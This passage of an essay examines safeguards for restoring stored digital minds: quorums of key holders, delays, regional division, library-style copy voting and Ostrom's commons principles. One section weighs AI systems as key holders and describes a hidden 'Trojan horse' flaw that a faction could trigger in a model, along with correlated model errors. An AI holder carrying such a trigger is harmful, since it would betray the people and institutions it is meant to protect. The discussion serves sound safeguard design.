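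Staggered terms prevent a faction from winning every seat in one election. Arbitrum, another blockchain network, elects its 12-member council six at a time, in a process that takes 49 days. Nine of the 12 must agree to act, so a faction that wins all six seats in one election cannot authorise anything alone, but it can block everything. If nine restoration holders served in three groups of three, with a threshold of five, a faction that won one election could neither authorise nor block a restoration, but winning two would let it authorise restorations. Staggering also slows the removal of a faction that has already won, and a 49-day election would leave seats empty for a long time after a catastrophe.

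Separate appointing bodies offer similar protection. If three bodies each choose three holders, no body's appointees can reach the threshold of five alone. But if the catastrophe comes while one body is refusing to fill its seats, only six holders are in place. With a 0.7 chance of survival for each holder, the risk of lockout rises from 9.9% to 58%. ENS reduces this danger by giving an empty seat to the next candidate in the ranking.

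A public delay gives others time to discover a mistake. ENS waits two days before carrying out a decision. Drift had no delay when it needed one, and is now adding one for sensitive changes. But a delay is useless if nobody is watching. Sky Mavis discovered the Ronin theft six days after it happened, when a user complained that they could not withdraw money.

Blockchain networks delay changes partly so that users can withdraw their money before a change they don't want. Stored minds cannot leave, so they depend on somebody else to object for them. The delay is also harder to enforce, because holders with enough key shares can decrypt a copy immediately. Custodians could enforce it by withholding all encrypted copies until the waiting period ends, provided the faction has no copy of its own. A month's wait does little harm while the copies are safe, and custodians can still move them if a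 building is failing.

Someone then has to be able to stop a bad decision during the delay. A second body that can pause restorations but never approve them is less dangerous than one with full powers, but it must not share members with the first. Arbitrum once had a group that could make delayed changes with seven of 12 signatures, and another that was supposed to stop bad changes with nine of 12. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) pointed out that both groups had the same 12 members. Once seven had agreed on a change, only five were left to oppose it, fewer than the nine needed to stop it. Arbitrum's voters chose to raise the threshold for delayed changes to nine.

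A faction can also capture the power to pause. In *Security Council*, the proposal that set up ENS's first council, alextnetto.eth admitted that a fully compromised council could cancel every decision, including one to remove it. The proposal therefore set an expiry date, after which anyone could end the council's power. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* compares two ways to limit individual pauses. On Scroll, a small group can pause everything indefinitely, but a minority of the network's council can lift the pause. Other networks use pauses that end automatically.

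For restoration, allowing one 30-day pause per proposal seems best. A faction that took over the body with the power to pause could then delay each person's return by at most a month, and restorations would still go ahead if that body stopped functioning. However, a faction could wait out the pause if nobody used the month to remove its members or move the copies beyond its reach.

Outside audits can find forgotten permissions like the one at Ronin, but they take time. Ronin first hoped to reopen its bridge by the end of April 2022, but it reopened on 28 June, three months after the closure, following two outside audits and an internal one. Drift has made its relaunch conditional on two independent audits. For an archive, regular audits before a catastrophe would not delay restoration, whereas a compulsory audit afterwards could delay everyone's. Auditors also learn where the weak points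 are, which makes them targets.

### AI systems as holders

AI holders might seem to avoid many of these problems, since they have no families to threaten and don't grow old. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that advanced AI "treaty bots" could enforce permanent treaties, constitutions and laws, though they think many uses would require AI of at least human-level general ability. Copying the enforcers exactly could keep them committed to the original agreement, whether it protected minority rights or tyrannical rule.

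In an archive, a treaty bot could hold a key share and use it only when a proposal met the charter's conditions, but getting rival parties to trust the bot is difficult. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the parties build it together so that both can understand it, but warn that one party might hide a "Trojan horse" that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it. This keeps the more skilled party from planting a flaw, but fails if the less skilled party can't build a capable enough system.

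Copies of a bot share its flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a faction can trigger a hidden flaw in a given model. With nine independently built models and a threshold of five, the risk of wrongful restoration is 0.09%. With nine copies of one model, it is 10%, and raising the threshold to nine doesn't help. The model's developer might also be able to change all nine copies through one update, so under L2BEAT's method they would count as one holder.

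Even without sabotage, similar models make similar mistakes, as the judges in Li and Hai's committees did. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate votes. When ρ is 0 this equals n, and when ρ is 1 it equals one. Exact copies that receive the same evidence and always answer it the same way have a correlation of 1. Copies whose answers vary somewhat do little better. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one agent working alone.

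Choosing models from different companies can still leave a quorum with far fewer independent votes than members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have agreed on a wrong answer less than once.

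Better models may even make more similar mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three companies' models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors overlapped so much that their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Panels that combined leading models with weaker ones made more independent errors, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate.

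These figures come from language tasks, and nobody has tested models on restoration decisions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that measured similarity can almost disappear if researchers choose a different baseline for how often independent models should agree. But when Kohli allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the shortfall remained. Human holders who share an AI adviser have the same problem.

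Copies of one model are better used as backups for a single seat, where they protect against broken hardware without adding votes. Until tests show that models from different companies fail independently, a charter should treat all its AI holders as one group and give them no more seats than a single controller may have, which is four if five of nine holders must approve a restoration. The five human holders could then still authorise a restoration on their own, which matters because an attack that destroyed every running digital mind might well destroy the AI holders too.

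## Dividing restoration among several jurisdictions

The safeguards described so far all protect a single quorum. If a majority of its holders leave their opponents in storage, nobody else can lawfully restore them. Under polycentric governance, one region can restore a person whom another has refused, but it can also make a mistake that the others would have prevented.

### Many centres or one scattered quorum

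The idea of polycentric governance comes from a dispute about American cities. Reformers wanted to merge the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of each metropolitan area into one government. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that the existing arrangement might work well. They called it polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts, or have some way to settle conflicts. Whether they do so in a particular place is an empirical question.

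Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called a single large metropolitan government "Gargantua". They thought it was suited to running harbours, airports and mass transit, but could take two or three years to repair a street, even when the residents were paying. They declined to say in advance whether one government or several would be better.

In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that the earlier article had seriously neglected the rules that independent centres share. He then described a polycentric order as one whose members act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. In a monocentric system, a single office or decision-making structure has the final power to make, enforce and change the law.

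Nine holders spread over three regions are still a single decision-making centre if any five of them can decide for everyone. Spreading them out protects them from a single bomb, but a rejected applicant still has nowhere else to apply. In a polycentric arrangement, the three holders in each region would decide on restorations there, and a refusal in one region would not bind the others.

Independent centres can also try different methods and learn from the results. Lewis and Aligica (2024), in *The Ostroms on self-governance*, trace this part of the theory to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the conditions it faces. Elinor Ostrom, who later drew up design principles for managing shared resources, took up the same idea. After a catastrophe, one region might restore fifty volunteers while the others waited to see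 whether hidden tampering showed up. The other regions would learn from this only if the first published its failures, and the volunteers would bear the risk.

### Which decisions belong where

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren give four criteria for the size of a governing unit. The unit should cover the whole problem it is trying to control, work at an efficient scale, represent the people its decisions affect, and respect local choice. Pasadena, for example, suffered badly from smog but was too small to control it, so the task passed to county districts and increasingly to the state of California.

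Applied to restoration, these criteria put different decisions at different levels.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to return, and from how old a backup | The stored person, through instructions left in advance | The effects fall mainly on that person |
| Who returns when, and on which machines | Each region's archive | Its staff know how much power and hardware they have |
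| How many minds each region may restore | All regions together | New residents affect shared elections and resources |
| Whether a second version of someone may run | All regions together | Both versions can make claims in any region |

The levels partly overlap. An archive that controls the order in which minds are restored could favour one party without breaking any limit on numbers, so the shared rules would have to forbid some reasons for delay as well as set a limit.

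A region could also decide whom to restore and rent the machines elsewhere, for example if it had lost its own data centres. The city of Lakewood, founded in 1954, similarly bought services from Los Angeles County instead of producing its own. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its support staff. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren warn that buying from outside can weaken local control and leave officials less informed. The danger is greater for a restored mind, because the host can copy or alter it.

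Whoever owns the scarce resource can also demand more than money. Los Angeles built the area's first big aqueduct alone and made its neighbours merge with the city to get a share of the water. The neighbours' resentment blocked further projects of that kind, and a coalition of cities later formed a joint district to bring in water from the Colorado River. A region with the last working data centre after a catastrophe would have similar power over other regions. The regions could reduce this risk by jointly building reserve machines in more than one place beforehand.

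### Requiring two regions out of three

A charter can protect regions from one another without making them fully independent. Under a nested rule, a restoration needs the approval of two of the three regions, and a region approves when two of its three holders do. Shamir's method can enforce this rule. Whoever sets up the key splits it into three regional shares, any two of which can recover the key, and then splits each regional share among that region's three holders so that any two of them can reconstruct it.

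With the example's figures, each holder survives with probability 0.7, so a region keeps at least two of its three holders with probability

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

The same formula, with 0.784 in place of 0.7, gives an 88.0% chance that at least two regions can act, so the risk of lockout is 12.0%. If each holder has a 10% chance of being compromised, a faction has a 2.8% chance of controlling any given region and a 0.23% chance of controlling two, which is enough to restore a mind wrongfully.

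The table compares this with a plain five-of-nine quorum and with a charter that lets any region restore anyone if two of its three holders vote for it. It assumes every region has copies of all the minds.

| | Plain 5 of 9 | Nested rule | Any region alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout, independent failures | 9.9% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| Wrongful restoration, independent failures | 0.09% | 0.23% | 8.2% |
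| Able to act after one region is destroyed | 42% | 61% | 95% |
| Wrongful restoration after one region is captured | 11.4% | 5.5% | 100% |

When holders fail independently, the nested rule leads to more lockouts and more wrongful restorations than the plain quorum. The two rules disagree about only 54 groups of holders. The nested rule accepts 27 groups of four, with two holders from each of two regions, that the plain quorum rejects. It rejects 27 groups of five, with one whole region and a single holder from each of the others, that the plain quorum accepts. When most holders survive, a particular group of five is more likely to be the surviving group than a particular group of four, so the nested rule makes lockout more common. It also makes wrongful restoration more common, because corrupting four particular holders is easier than corrupting five.

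When a whole region is destroyed or captured, however, the nested rule does better than the plain quorum. After one region is destroyed, the plain quorum needs five of the six remaining holders, while the nested rule needs only two of the three in each surviving region. A faction that captures all three holders in one region can control a plain quorum by capturing any two of the other six, but under the nested rule those two must come from the same region.

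The nested rule therefore makes sense only if regional disasters are likely enough. If at most one region can fail as a whole, the nested rule has a lower risk of lockout when the chance of losing an entire region is above about 10%, and a lower risk of wrongful restoration when the chance of a faction capturing an entire region is above about 2.3%. Regional division is useful against threats that can affect every holder in a region at once, such as a government that can arrest them all, an earthquake or the failure of a shared power grid. It is not a good response to bribery, old age or phishing, which affect individuals wherever they live. The nested rule also makes an attack easier for someone who can choose targets freely, since four well-chosen holders are enough either to authorise a restoration or to block one.

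The boundaries also have to contain the particular threat. If three regions have separate courts but share one cloud provider, an arrest in one region would leave the other two able to act, but a software failure at the provider could stop all three.

Any two pairs of regions share a region, and any two pairs of holders within that region share a holder. As in a plain quorum, that shared holder, if honest, can refuse to approve a second version of someone who is already running. Letting each region act alone would remove this protection.

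### When regions disagree

Suppose the eastern region refuses to restore a man because its experts think attackers altered his backup, but the western region examines the same file and restores him. If the backup is intact, the west's independence has saved him, but if attackers did alter it, a corrupted mind is now running and can reach the east over the network. The disagreement alone doesn't show which region is wrong.

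Applicants will soon learn to use such differences. If each holder judges a proposal correctly 70% of the time, a region's two-of-three vote is right 78% of the time. A harmful proposal put to one region passes 22% of the time, but if it is put to all three in turn, it passes somewhere 52% of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse, with regions in place of individuals. The nested rule would let the proposal through 12% of the time. These figures assume that the regions make their mistakes independently. If they relied on the same evidence, applying to all three would raise the chance of approval by less. Harmful proposals can pass this way without anyone being dishonest, since most families would try every region that might bring someone back.

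Regions that act alone can also restore two versions of one woman, each lawful in the region where she lives. A court could award her house to one of them, but both would still exist. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren describe a similar limit on what courts can do. They note that water officials in southern California recognised, after years of litigation, that no lawsuit had ever produced more water.

Regions may also race one another to restore people. If the first region to restore a surgeon gains her work and taxes, and the others must then leave her alone, a region that spends a month checking for tampering will lose her to one that spends a day. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren describe the same problem with pollution. A city that enforces strict rules alone puts its businesses at a disadvantage, so each city excuses its inaction by pointing to its neighbours. For people who are expensive to run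 or need a lot of help, each region may instead wait for another to take them.

*Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, a draft by the political scientist Michael McGinnis (2016), lists coordination failures among six typical weaknesses of polycentric systems. He adds that citizens may struggle to know which official to hold responsible for a bad result. A family refused by one jurisdiction and ignored by another would have that difficulty, and would also have had to apply twice.

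### A register, a notice period and mutual recognition

A shared register could prevent most accidental duplicates. It would list who is running, where, and from which backup. No region could start a mind without first making an entry. If a single office kept the register, a faction in that office could block anyone's restoration by inventing an entry. Each region should therefore keep its own copy, with an entry taking effect once two of the three regions confirm it. They would check only whether the person was already running, not whether restoring them was wise. One dishonest region could still help two rival entries take effect by confirming both. Adding a fourth region and requiring three confirmations would prevent this. A register also cannot reveal minds run in secret.

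The register is least useful when communications fail, because a cut-off region cannot get its entries confirmed. To get around this, everyone could name a home region in advance. The home region could restore its own people at any time, while other regions would always need its confirmation. Two regions that followed this rule would never restore the same person, even if they could not reach each other. But if a catastrophe destroyed someone's home region, that person would have to wait until the other regions had established that it was gone, which might take a long time.

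Under a notice period, each region would announce a restoration perhaps 30 days ahead so that the others could object, as with the delay before a single quorum's restorations. If the first announcement won, though, regions would race to announce. A better rule would treat all claims made within the same 30 days as simultaneous and decide between them by the person's own instructions, or by lottery if there were none. A region could then spend a month on its checks without a faster region's claim taking priority.

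Mutual recognition means that each region accepts the others' decisions, and its effects depend on which decisions it covers. Every region should probably treat a person restored elsewhere as a person, even if it would have refused to restore them itself. Otherwise someone could lose all legal protection by moving to another region's machines. Full political rights are a harder case, because if every region recognized them, the most lenient region could add voters to everyone's elections. The limit on the number of people restored would have to apply before those votes counted.

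If the three regions recognised each other's refusals, applicants could not keep applying until one approved. The chance that a harmful proposal eventually passes would fall from 52% to 22%, but the chance that a good one fails would rise from 1% to 22%. A person's enemies could also sabotage that person's restoration by filing a deliberately weak application in the strictest region, whose refusal would bind all three. A refusal could instead bind the other regions for a year, or until new evidence appeared if that came sooner.

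Someone also has to enforce the rules when a region breaks them. Switching off the person it restored would punish the wrong party, so the penalty should fall on the region, for example a cut in the number of minds it may restore the following year. But a heavy penalty might drive the region out of the agreement.

Water suppliers in southern California that pumped from the same underground basins relied on the state courts to settle disputes. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren think local agencies liked courts because judges took one case at a time, kept to issues that the parties had defined, and exercised little control afterwards. Asking the state legislature to settle a dispute could bring in unrelated interests and reduce the agencies' independence. To avoid that, the agencies often negotiated among themselves, usually in secret, and each could veto a deal it disliked. Regions that shared an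 archive would have the same reasons to bargain privately. A secret bargain over whose people return first would be hard for anyone outside it to challenge, especially the people still in storage, so a court with public hearings seems the better model.

### How libraries agree on a genuine copy

When regions disagree about whether a backup is genuine, their archives can compare copies. Libraries have worked on a similar problem since academic journals moved online and publishers began renting access instead of selling copies. In the LOCKSS programme (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), which about 50 libraries had been testing since 1999, each library keeps its own copies of journals on a cheap computer. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a voting system that finds and repairs damaged copies without a central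 authority.

About every three months, each computer calls a poll on each volume it holds. It invites a random sample of other computers with the same volume to vote, and each calculates a fresh fingerprint of its own copy, a short number that changes if the file does. In the simulations, a computer invited 20 others and needed at least 10 votes. If no more than three votes failed to match its copy, it kept the copy. If no more than three matched, it fetched a replacement from one of the voters whose copy differed and counted again. Any result in between set off an alarm for a human to investigate.

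The alarm makes secret tampering difficult, because an attacker who controls half the voters in a poll will split the vote, which alerts the librarian. The attacker also cannot rush, because a computer changes its copy only after a poll it has called itself. Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 computers facing an attacker with unlimited computing power, who behaved well for up to 20 years while recommending allies to the others, and then attacked for up to ten. Even starting with a third of the computers, the attacker raised a reader's chance of getting a damaged copy by no more than 3.5 percentage points. Above a third, the risk of permanent damage increased gradually.

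Custodians of stored minds could run the same kind of poll without being able to read the copies, by comparing fingerprints of the encrypted files. The files would have to be identical, so if one custodian changed ciphers, all the others would have to make exactly the same change. The poll would also need many custodians. With only three, a captured custodian and one whose copy was damaged in the same way would outvote the honest one. A poll of twenty is realistic if each copy takes up a few terabytes, but not if it is a brain scan that fills a zettabyte.

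LOCKSS avoids long-term secrets such as encryption keys, because secrets tend to leak over the decades and are almost impossible to check or repair. This design principle is harder to apply to an archive of minds, which can't do without such secrets because anyone could run an unencrypted copy. Polls would protect the files but would not make the key shares any safer.

A poll also shows only which version most archives have. If attackers altered a mind before its backup, every archive would hold the same corrupted file and the vote would be unanimous. LOCKSS libraries reduce a related risk by each collecting a journal directly from the publisher, and archives could similarly each collect a backup directly from the running mind. If the east has a March backup and the west has one from August, both may be genuine, and the person's instructions or the shared rules should then decide which to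 use.

### Whether overlap makes an archive safer

Keeping several archives, sets of experts and regional authorities may make restoration more reliable, even though the duplication looks wasteful and an administrator might want to merge them. The political scientist Martin Landau defended this kind of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). His opening example is a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau applies to organisations the mathematician John von Neumann's result that adding spare parts one at a time makes a system's reliability grow geometrically. Without spares, a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 37% of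 the time.

Landau also thought that overlap helps organisations notice their mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that nobody could detect the errors of an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". The LOCKSS polls also rely on overlap, because a library with the only copy of a journal has nothing to compare it with.

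His argument fits some parts of an archive better than others. A spare way of steering an aircraft can only help, because everyone aboard wants the rudder to work. But a spare authority to restore minds can also act when it shouldn't. Letting any region act alone makes lockout much rarer but wrongful restoration far more common. Extra copies and extra checks carry much less of this risk.

Extra checks can backfire, however. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might make them less secure. The designer Don Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). One event can disable every backup, as when damage to one part of a DC-10 airliner cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People also check less carefully when they know that others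 are checking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Finally, people who feel safer take more risks, as drivers may when they wear seat belts.

Suppose three regions each check a backup for tampering, and each misses it 10% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that the tampering exploits a flaw in software they all use, the overall risk is at least 2%, however many regions take part. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives this as a general limit. If each region instead relies on the others and becomes so careless that it misses half of all tampering, together they miss 12.5% of it, which is worse than the 10% that one careful region would miss alone.

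Nobody knows whether archive staff would become that careless. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding guards might still help substantially. He also cited interviews and other evidence that guards at some American plants had responded in harmful ways to the increases after 2001.

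Landau's case for overlap therefore holds for archives only if the regions check backups independently. They could use different software and record their verdict on each backup before seeing the others' verdicts, so that no region could copy an answer or assume another had done the work. Auditors could also include a few deliberately altered backups and publish how many each region caught.

Norman warns that the most dedicated workers will get round any safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords. If a 30-day notice period kept a hospital without its only surgeon, someone at the archive would probably find a way to start her early. A charter would do better to include an emergency procedure that shortens the notice period and requires a second region's consent than to leave the staff to invent one.

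## What Ostrom's work on commons supports

Safeguards last longer when the people they restrain mostly choose to follow them. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared groups that had kept to their own rules for centuries with groups whose rules had failed. Each group shared a common-pool resource, such as a pasture, fishery or irrigation canal. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users would ruin these resources unless a government or private owner took charge. Ostrom used other researchers' detailed case studies to show that users sometimes manage them well on their own, and to work out why only some do.

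### Taking turns with water in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, Spain, share the Turia River, whose flow varies greatly from year to year. Eighty-four farmers met in 1435 to approve written rules for two irrigation canals. Some of the customs were already centuries old, and Ostrom thinks farmers there have governed their canals for close to 1,000 years.

When water is short, the farms along a canal take it in a fixed order. Each farmer may use as much as the crops need, but a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line therefore waits nearby and can easily see whether the one before is cheating. Paid guards also patrol the canals. They answer to an official whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the same canal. Disputes go to a court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. It uses no lawyers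 and decides immediately, and the official from the canal in question doesn't take part.

Stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop, yet few seem to have done it. Castellón, which had a similar system, recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most of them small. About 42%, or roughly 200 a year, were for trying to get water illegally. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal, which makes one recorded attempt for every 125 chances. The true rate was higher, since some thieves must have escaped notice.

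### Too many nets at Mawelle

In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers worked from the beach with large nets, which they launched in a numbered sequence so that everyone got a turn in good conditions. The sequence did not limit the number of nets. By 1945 there were 71, and each new net was reducing the total return. The following year a government official agreed to a limit of 77, which slowed the growth for almost two decades.

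In 1964 an entrepreneur called David Mahattea, who had found it hard to buy into the existing nets, asked his member of parliament for permission to add more. The leader of another faction then backed an opposition candidate, who agreed to register more nets and won the next election. The two leaders added 24 nets to the 84 already in use. The other fishers resisted by restarting the sequence before the new nets had a turn. One family had shares in both net 84 and net 1, so it kept net 84 ashore and launched net 1. This worked twice. In 1966 both sides launched at once and fought at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971, an owner with a single share fished in the best season only about one year in three and did not earn a living in the other two.

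Ostrom stresses that the fishers knew what extra nets would do and could run a complicated rota. They failed because politicians could overrule any limit they tried to enforce. This danger would be worse for an archive of stored minds. Mahattea's politician could expect one faction's support in return for his favour, but a politician who got thousands of grateful people restored before an election would add voters to the electorate.

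### Eight principles and how they have held up

Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the long-lived cases. The eighth applies to larger systems. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles against 77 cases from 91 later studies and split three of them in two. The table shows how often communities managed their resource successfully with and without each principle in place. The totals differ because many case studies did not mention every principle.

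| Principle | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Those who benefit more contribute more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
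| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Large systems have several levels, with small groups inside bigger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

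Every feature was associated with success, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the last. Two forests in Nepal illustrate why it might matter whom monitors answer to. In one, local users paid and supervised the forest guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no say, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

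These are correlations, though, and they rest on what each case's author chose to report. Causation can also run the other way. In a study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated. Success may likewise make it easier for a community to maintain its courts and meetings.

Cox and colleagues covered only communities that manage natural resources, and two later Sri Lankan studies covered similar ones. Gammanpila (2024) assessed three trap fisheries, with 8, 38 and about 3,000 fishers. *Drama of the Commons in Small-Scale Shrimp Aquaculture in Northwestern, Sri Lanka* (2015) examined shrimp farmers who owned their ponds individually but drew water from one connected source, under rules their cooperatives had designed. Regions with their own data centres and a shared power grid would be in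 a similar position to the shrimp farmers. A quorum of nine holders is about the size of the smallest fishery. But unlike the fishers, who made rules for themselves, the nine holders would be making rules for a million other people.

### What the principles would require of an archive

Ostrom's first principle, clearly defined boundaries, would require a register of who is in storage, the date of each backup and who may apply on that person's behalf, along with an inventory of the machines and power available. Some critics find Ostrom's boundaries too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping pastures as conditions change. An archive would need some of that flexibility, because if the register closed on the day of the catastrophe, a woman whose only surviving copy turned up later in a private vault would have no claim.

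The Swiss village of Törbel offers a good model of rules that suit local conditions. Since 1517, villagers have been allowed to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A region could similarly restore only as many minds as it could keep running through its worst month for electricity. Törbel's households also cut timber together, stacked it in roughly equal piles and drew lots for the piles, so nobody gained by making one pile bigger. After dealing with urgent cases, archive staff could divide the people waiting into comparable groups and draw lots for the order of restoration.

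The principle that contributions should match benefits is riskier. It makes sense for regions, which could receive machine time in proportion to what they spend on upkeep. But applying it to individuals would put the rich first, because people in storage cannot work for their place in the queue.

People affected by the rules should be able to help change them. Anyone with a backup could vote on the charter before a catastrophe and regain that vote when restored. Those still in storage would need a representative.

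Monitors should answer to those representatives and to waiting families, since the holders are among the people the monitors have to watch. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) adapts all eight principles for groups that share data. Its version of monitoring includes checking that the data are intact and tracking who gets access to them. An archive would need both. It could also publish the restoration schedule, copying the safeguard that takes the least effort in Valencia, because the family of the person due next month has a strong reason to check who is taking this month's places.

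Penalties should start small because some offenders have a decent excuse. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once caught thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save their vegetables. The village still fined them, but had them donate to the school instead of paying the usual fine in sake. An archive might be similarly lenient with staff who restored a surgeon a week early. A region that secretly restored 50,000 supporters before an election should face a severe penalty for its first offence. Ostrom's principle allows this because the penalty depends on the seriousness of the breach as well as on repetition.

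A weekly hearing like Valencia's would suit disputes over which backup to use or whom to restore next. Any judge from the region concerned would stand aside. Some cases, such as suspected tampering, would need experts and more time. Governments would also have to recognise the archive's rules before the catastrophe and agree not to add people to the queue. Ostrom's last principle, small groups inside bigger ones, resembles the nested rule under which two of three regions must agree.

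### Where the comparison breaks down

Cox and colleagues counted a case as successful if the community looked after its resource over the long term. By that standard, an archive that kept every copy intact and never ran one would be a success. But stored minds, unlike a pasture, are people, and for them this would be the same as lockout.

The evidence on commons applies better to the number and pace of restorations than to the stored copies themselves. A stored copy doesn't behave like a common-pool resource, because reading it doesn't use it up and encryption makes it easy to keep people out. Restorations, however, draw on computing power, electricity and political influence, which are all scarce. If a region adds 500,000 restored people to a shared electorate of two million, each existing vote loses a fifth of its weight. The region gets all of its new residents' work and taxes, while the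 other regions lose some of their political influence. Similarly, the owner of an extra net in the Mawelle fishery kept its catch, while everyone's turn to fish came round less often.

Boundaries also serve a morally different purpose in an archive than in a commons. Törbel's rules of 1483 stopped outsiders who bought land in the village from using the common pasture. Ostrom regards this kind of exclusion as necessary because newcomers could otherwise take what others had worked to maintain. In an archive, the outsiders are the people in storage, who have the most to lose from exclusion. Those already running would have a motive to keep the machines for themselves.

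The commons users Ostrom studied also had centuries to learn. She thought it almost impossible for them to have got their working rules right at the first attempt, or even after several. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* treats every policy as an experiment that may fail. Her findings may still be useful for a catastrophe that happens only once, because the restoration itself could be gradual. Restoring a million people at 10,000 a month would take more than eight years, so custodians could learn from mistakes with the first groups and treat later ones better. They could also practise beforehand on the ordinary equipment failures that destroy a single running mind.

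This doesn't help the people who come back first, or anyone harmed by an irreversible early decision. The first to return might also use their votes to shape the rules in their favour.

Another difference is that the farmers in Valencia could all hurt one another, since anyone who stole water one week might be waiting for it the next. The political scientists Singleton and Taylor argued that this mutual vulnerability is the underlying cause of Ostrom's successes, because it lets some communities establish and keep the principles when others can't. Cox and colleagues accept that the principles leave out important causes, but do not think this invalidates the evidence for them. Holders are not vulnerable to people in storage, who cannot retaliate. A charter could create a little vulnerability by requiring that some holders have their own backups in the archive, since they might one day depend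 on the same rules. Those holders would need to stay out of decisions about their own families.

Ostrom's principles on monitoring, disputes and penalties carry over best, because they deal with powerful people who may break rules, and an archive would have many of them. Government recognition carries over too, though it could also protect an archive that a faction had captured. Clear boundaries are useful for recording who has a claim, but harmful if used to keep people out. Participation carries over least well, because it works in an irrigation system when farmers know their own fields and can complain, and a representative can only partly replace that for an archived mind.

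### Doubts about larger and more complicated systems

Several scholars doubt that principles drawn from villages apply to much larger systems. Cox and colleagues found it plausible that some of the principles do, but had no data on large systems. One of the failures Ostrom studied supports the doubters. Her chapter *Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities* describes groundwater users in San Bernardino County, California, who were still pumping too much after going to court and setting up a special district. Similar arrangements had worked in nearby basins, but worked less well across a whole region.

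The evidence on polycentric governance covers larger systems and is mixed. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, collected 179 articles published between 2006 and 2020 and examined 112 closely. About half of the 112 assessed how well such systems performed. Many found better use of natural resources or a better ability to adapt, while others found systems that were ineffective or shifted burdens onto outsiders. At least a dozen reported higher coordination costs. The articles defined their terms so differently that Baldwin and colleagues had to give up a systematic comparison. Most of the 179 articles covered two years or less, which is too short to show whether a system lasts.

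Several of the studies found that dispersed authority helped people cope with shocks only when the separate centres could coordinate and exchange information. Regions cut off from one another by a catastrophe would lose this benefit when they most needed it, so they should have radio or couriers as a backup.

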